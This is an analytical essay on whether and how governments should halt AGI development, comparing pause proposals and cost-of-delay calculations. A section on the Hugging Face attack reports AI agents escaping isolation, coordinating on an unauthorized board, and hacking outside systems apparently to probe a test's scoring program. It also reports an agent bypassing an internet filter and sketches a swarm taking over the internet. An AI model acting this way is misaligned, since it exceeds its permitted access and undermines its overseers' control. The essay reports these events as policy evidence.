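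Defenders of the numbers reply that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. Suppose a government would ban any technology that it expected to kill more than 1,000 people a year on average. If it allows AI, and counts only expected deaths, it is behaving as if the annual chance of extinction were below

$$\frac{1{,}000}{8.2 \times 10^{9}},$$

or about one in 8 million. Another government might halt AI even though it thinks the delay will cost a million lives a year in missed medical advances. It is behaving as if the risk were above one in 8,200. It would be better for both governments to state these figures, so that others can question them.

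Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that are worth having whether the risk is large or negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks are a likely example. Many decisions can be made this way without relying on an implicit estimate of the risk, but a halt is expensive and its value depends heavily on how large the risk is.

The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't make the available estimates any better. The second government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below one in 8,200 a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3% is about one in 2,600 a year, which would justify the halt, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 20,000, which would not. Under Russell's limit this disagreement wouldn't matter, because even the superforecasters' figure is almost 5,000 times that limit.

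## Proposals to halt development, and the cost of waiting

A government that wanted to halt AGI development would have to decide which work to stop, who could let it resume, and under what conditions. The main proposals since 2025 differ widely on these points, and most don't require a risk figure.

### What would stop, and until when

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) grades AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, defined as matching human experts at the system's best tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so it would need only a safety audit before release. If a system is strong in two of the properties, its developer would have to show national authorities that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. The institute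 put OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, in this group.

A system counts as AGI if it is strong in all three. The authorities would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began. Before deployment, the developer would have to prove mathematically that people could control the system and that it would never resist being turned off. Nobody could use more than $10^{27}$ operations to train a model until governments agreed to lift that cap.

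The institute therefore wants a bound on risk for systems like o3, but would let the authorities choose the number. It repeats the mistaken claim that American reactors must show a meltdown risk below one in a million. For AGI, it wants a proof instead of a number. A proof doesn't measure how likely its assumptions are to be wrong, so the proposal requires no risk figure for the systems that could do the most harm, even though a proof sounds stricter.

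The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo. Sensibly, scientists would judge how large the risk is and the public would decide whether to accept it. But the statement doesn't put a number on "safely", which leaves the word as vague as "low" in Anthropic's risk reports.

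Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop all training above $10^{24}$ operations, a thousandth of the institute's cap. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing AI systems, but the coalition would also restrict research that made training more efficient. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades. Scher and his co-authors argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but they don't say what chance would be low enough to lift the ban.

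In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies would have to stop training or modifying systems above $10^{25}$ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. Its definition of superintelligence covers AI that surpasses people in most fields, which could include what others call AGI.

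Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he argued that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of models that couldn't yet act as agents to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models if companies slowed down.

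Amodei instead wants a law that lets regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI"), an agency would also set capability levels that companies could exceed only after improving safety to match. He gives no values for these levels. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. OpenAI's similar proposal for common thresholds, published on the same day, 30 November, would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limit as safeguards improved.

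| Proposal | What stops | When it can resume | Risk figure needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's tiers | Deployment without the required assurance; training above $10^{27}$ operations | Developer supplies a bound or proof; governments lift the cap | Only for systems strong in two properties |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No |
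| MIRI treaty | Training above $10^{24}$ operations, and some research | Researchers solve critical alignment problems | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Training above $10^{25}$ operations; superintelligence | Federal safety rules exist; never for superintelligence | No |
| Amodei's law | Training or release beyond set levels of capability | Safety catches up | No |
| OpenAI's limits | Progress beyond set levels of capability | Developer demonstrates safeguards | No |

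Nearly all the numbers in these proposals are amounts of computing or lengths of time. These are much easier to check than a probability, which is a good reason to use them. But a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would be within the institute's cap while using ten times the computing of the bill's threshold and 100 times that of the treaty's. The choice between these limits depends on how dangerous such a model is, which nobody can reliably calculate.

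### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

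Amodei writes that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The attack did little damage, but he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is equally misaligned might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to stop this attack. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would leave the danger inside the companies much as it is now.

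A limit on internal use would have covered the attack, but OpenAI was running the kind of test that a regulator would want before judging how dangerous the agents were. If developers had to bound the risk before any testing, they could never collect much of the evidence they needed. A regulator could instead start by requiring developers to show that agents could not reach other computers from the test environment. This claim is narrower than one about everything an AGI might do, and outside engineers could check it.

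OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

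These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work quickly, even when competition is fierce. But each pause began after something had gone wrong, as with the grounding of the 737 MAX, and not because a risk estimate had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's next delay was more precautionary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. This delay is closer to what supporters of a halt want, although the company alone decides whether its progress is sufficient.

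Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models, except for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. If self-improvement needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, he reasons, the rule would add 12 weeks in total, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be even shorter, because Anthropic could continue the research with older models during each wait.

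### What governments have done

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to slow it down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

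Later that month, the two governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which contain no limit on development. Trump and six technology companies also signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

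Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. (Trump's administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same trip, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

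An American law is also unlikely soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. But Trump could veto it, and one of his executive orders already rules out compulsory licences for new models.

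### Would rivals stop?

The obvious objection to any halt is that other developers will continue. Scher and colleagues accept that this would happen if only one country stopped. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. Competition within the United States is just as close. While Anthropic was holding back new frontier models, Google released four within about five weeks. OpenAI says its own September pause was costly, and Anews reports that OpenAI wants common standards partly so that careful companies don't fall behind.

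The Future of Life Institute replies that an uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any enemy would, so nobody would gain by winning the race. This is a good answer if both governments believe it. A government that puts the danger at 50% has strong reason to stop even if its rival doesn't, but one that puts it at 1% and thinks defeat would be a disaster may prefer to race. Personal interests could make this worse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that people who mainly value their own survival should accept larger gambles on AI than would be best for humanity. An ageing ruler who hoped for a cure might be such a person.

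The MIRI treaty therefore relies on inspection as well as goodwill. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the time they would need to reach the treaty's limit is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds,}$$

or about two years. A secret project would need many times more chips to train a large model quickly, and they would use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could look for both. They would have more trouble finding a better training method, which a few people could develop on paper.

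Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts much of the concern about China but thinks it is only an argument against a unilateral pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons for continuing, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even to such a pause. Russell's limit would test the claim about safety, because a company that can build AGI safely should be able to show how it knows.

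### Would a pause make the next jump larger?

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at EleutherAI, argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause because nobody could use them for larger models. When the pause ended, developers could advance very quickly, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes than steady progress would.

The jump could be large. Suppose the computing power available for one training run grows fourfold each year, and better methods make each operation three times as useful. After a three-year pause, a developer could train a model with

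$$4^3 \times 3^3 \approx 1{,}700$$

times as much effective computing power as before. Without the pause, the industry would have covered the same distance in several smaller steps, and engineers could have studied each model before building the next.

A regulator could prevent the jump by raising the limit gradually when the pause ended. It could also slow the accumulation, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. The treaty goes further by restricting research. But these measures require governments to keep control of the limit for years after the pause, and a new government might abolish it abruptly. A fixed limit on computing also becomes less protective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues admit that models trained at their limit will become more capable, potentially much more.

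A requirement for a risk bound handles this problem better than a pause with a fixed end date. Spare chips don't help a developer meet the standard, and a system 1,700 times larger would have to meet the same standard as a smaller one. But if developers were waiting for a breakthrough in safety, several might meet the standard at once, each with a stockpile of chips ready.

Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need powerful models to work on, because they learn by trying methods and seeing what goes wrong. This was a strong point in 2023, but it is weaker now because a halt could leave current models running, and Amodei calls these "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Researchers still couldn't observe problems that appear only in more capable systems, so they might not get enough evidence to bound the risk of AGI.

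### A ban without an end

A limit that nobody can ever meet amounts to a permanent ban. Russell accepts that outcome, but many people who would support a ten-year pause would not. The Future of Life Institute says humanity would lose little, because more limited AI tools could provide almost all the benefits people want from AGI. AlphaFold is a good example of such a tool, but it isn't evidence that these tools could do most of what AGI might do.

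Legislators could make the limit expire after ten years unless they renewed it. This would force them to reconsider what is lost by waiting, but companies could lobby against renewal instead of working on safety. Legislators could also require a bound of one in 1,000 at first and tighten it as methods improve. That would give developers a target they could meet sooner, but the public would have to accept a far higher risk in the meantime. Even a very strict limit would let developers resume if they met it, unlike the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence.

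Other critics worry about who would benefit from the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules that apply to them and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulators in check. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, claims that the outside evaluators would have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

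The concern about cost is reasonable. If a safety case cost $50 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but all of it at a company with revenue of $50 million. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, so small companies would be exempt until they tried to compete with the leaders. Governments could reduce the burden by paying the evaluators, and could protect the evaluators' independence by choosing them.

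A halt could also help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its terms. If it capped computing at a level they hadn't yet reached, smaller companies could catch up. Under the MIRI treaty, companies could keep using models trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, but nobody could train a new one that large. Companies that already had such models would face little new competition while the halt lasted.

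### The price of a year

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then cost the lives of

$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.73\%$$

of the people now alive. If AGI caused extinction, everyone would die. Someone who wants to save as many people now alive as possible should therefore wait a year only if the wait reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points.

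The same calculation gives the longest wait that a larger or smaller reduction in risk would justify. Russell's limit is on risk per year, but the last row treats it as the total risk from launching AGI once.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 1% | About 12 years |
| From 1% to 0.1% | About 15 months |
| From 0.1% to one in 100 million | About 7 weeks |

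These figures support a long halt if the risk is anywhere near 10% and the halt would reduce it, but they don't support Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Once the risk has fallen to 0.1%, eliminating the rest would justify a delay of only seven weeks, and proving that the risk had fallen to Russell's limit would probably take much longer.

The assumption that AGI would prevent every death overstates the harm of waiting. Better medicine might take years to reach everyone, and some people would still die in accidents and wars. If AI tools that remained legal during the halt could prevent a third of the deaths, a year's wait would need to reduce the risk by only 0.49 percentage points. In addition, many of those who die each year are old. If AGI only postponed their deaths by a few years, they would lose much less by missing it than a child would lose through extinction. But if AGI could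 make old people young again, they might lose centuries of life by missing it.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who worked with Tegmark on the risk from particle accelerators, takes that last possibility seriously. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could reduce their risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the choice is between launching now, with a chance $x$ of killing everyone, and never launching, a launch increases life expectancy when

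$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

Bostrom compares AGI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. For anyone who cares only about people now alive, this is a serious argument against a permanent ban. It is a much weaker argument against a temporary ban, because a patient can often wait for a better surgeon.

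He therefore also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. A simple version counts lives instead of years. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The fourth would remove only about 0.63, less than the 0.73 points lost to deaths during that year, so the best time to launch is after three years. If the risk halved every month, the best wait would be seven months. If it fell by only a twentieth each year, the first year would remove 0.5 points, and there would be no reason to wait.

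Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays when safety improves at a moderate-to-slow rate. The best delay is less than ten years in most of his cases. It is longer if people care less about the distant future, and usually shorter if life would be much better after AGI.

For many of his settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, so that engineers could study the actual system. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on this plan, because OpenAI's agents did harm while the company was still studying them. The plan works only if developers can contain an AGI during the pause.

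Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he should have more to gain from haste than the young, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### How much risk is growth worth?

AGI could also make people richer. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains.

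Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the risk to people's lives. Jones assumes that people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. As they get richer, that multiple rises, because they have more to lose and need additional money less. Society should stop when the multiple reaches

$$\frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10.$$

How soon this happens depends on how quickly money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, the multiple after $T$ years is $6 + 0.1T$, which reaches 10 after 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction along the way would be

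$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 40} \approx 33\%.$$

If the benefit of extra money falls faster, so that each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, the multiple is $7c - 1$, where $c$ is consumption relative to the start. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which happens after about four and a half years, when the cumulative risk of extinction is 4%.

People who agree completely about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether to use it for four years or 40. Neither group would demand a limit as strict as Russell's. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does, so even rich people would have a strong reason to keep using AI.

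### Counting people not yet born

So far the cost-of-delay calculation has treated extinction as 8.2 billion deaths. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years with the same number of births, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives. If we count them equally with people now alive, a year's wait is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than

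$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{1.3 \text{ trillion}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about one in 22,000. Reducing the risk from 0.1% to one in 100 million would then justify a wait of about 22 years instead of seven weeks. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, it would justify about 2,200 years.

Bostrom himself made the best-known version of this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because humanity could spread through space and survive for billions of years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out. In the online version, he warns that anyone seeking the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors.

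Some philosophers reject the longer count because a person who never exists can't be worse off for not existing. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly for those it kills, and the seven-week wait is unchanged. Others think extinction would be a far greater loss because it would end everything humanity might still do. How strict the limit should be depends more on this disagreement than on any fact about AI.

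Counting future generations doesn't justify waiting forever, because humanity could go extinct in other ways while it waits. Suppose war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a one in 10,000 risk of extinction each year, and a safe AGI would remove that risk. To be worthwhile, a year's wait would then have to reduce the risk from AI by at least one in 10,000. Reducing the risk from AI from one in 1,000 to one in 100 million would therefore justify waiting at most 10 years, however many future people we count.

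The case for all these waits depends on the risk falling over time, and nobody knows how fast it would fall. If ten years of research lowered the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9%, the halt would cause up to 600 million deaths and prevent an expected 82 million, counting only people now alive. Counting 10,000 years of descendants as well, it would save an expected 13 billion lives.
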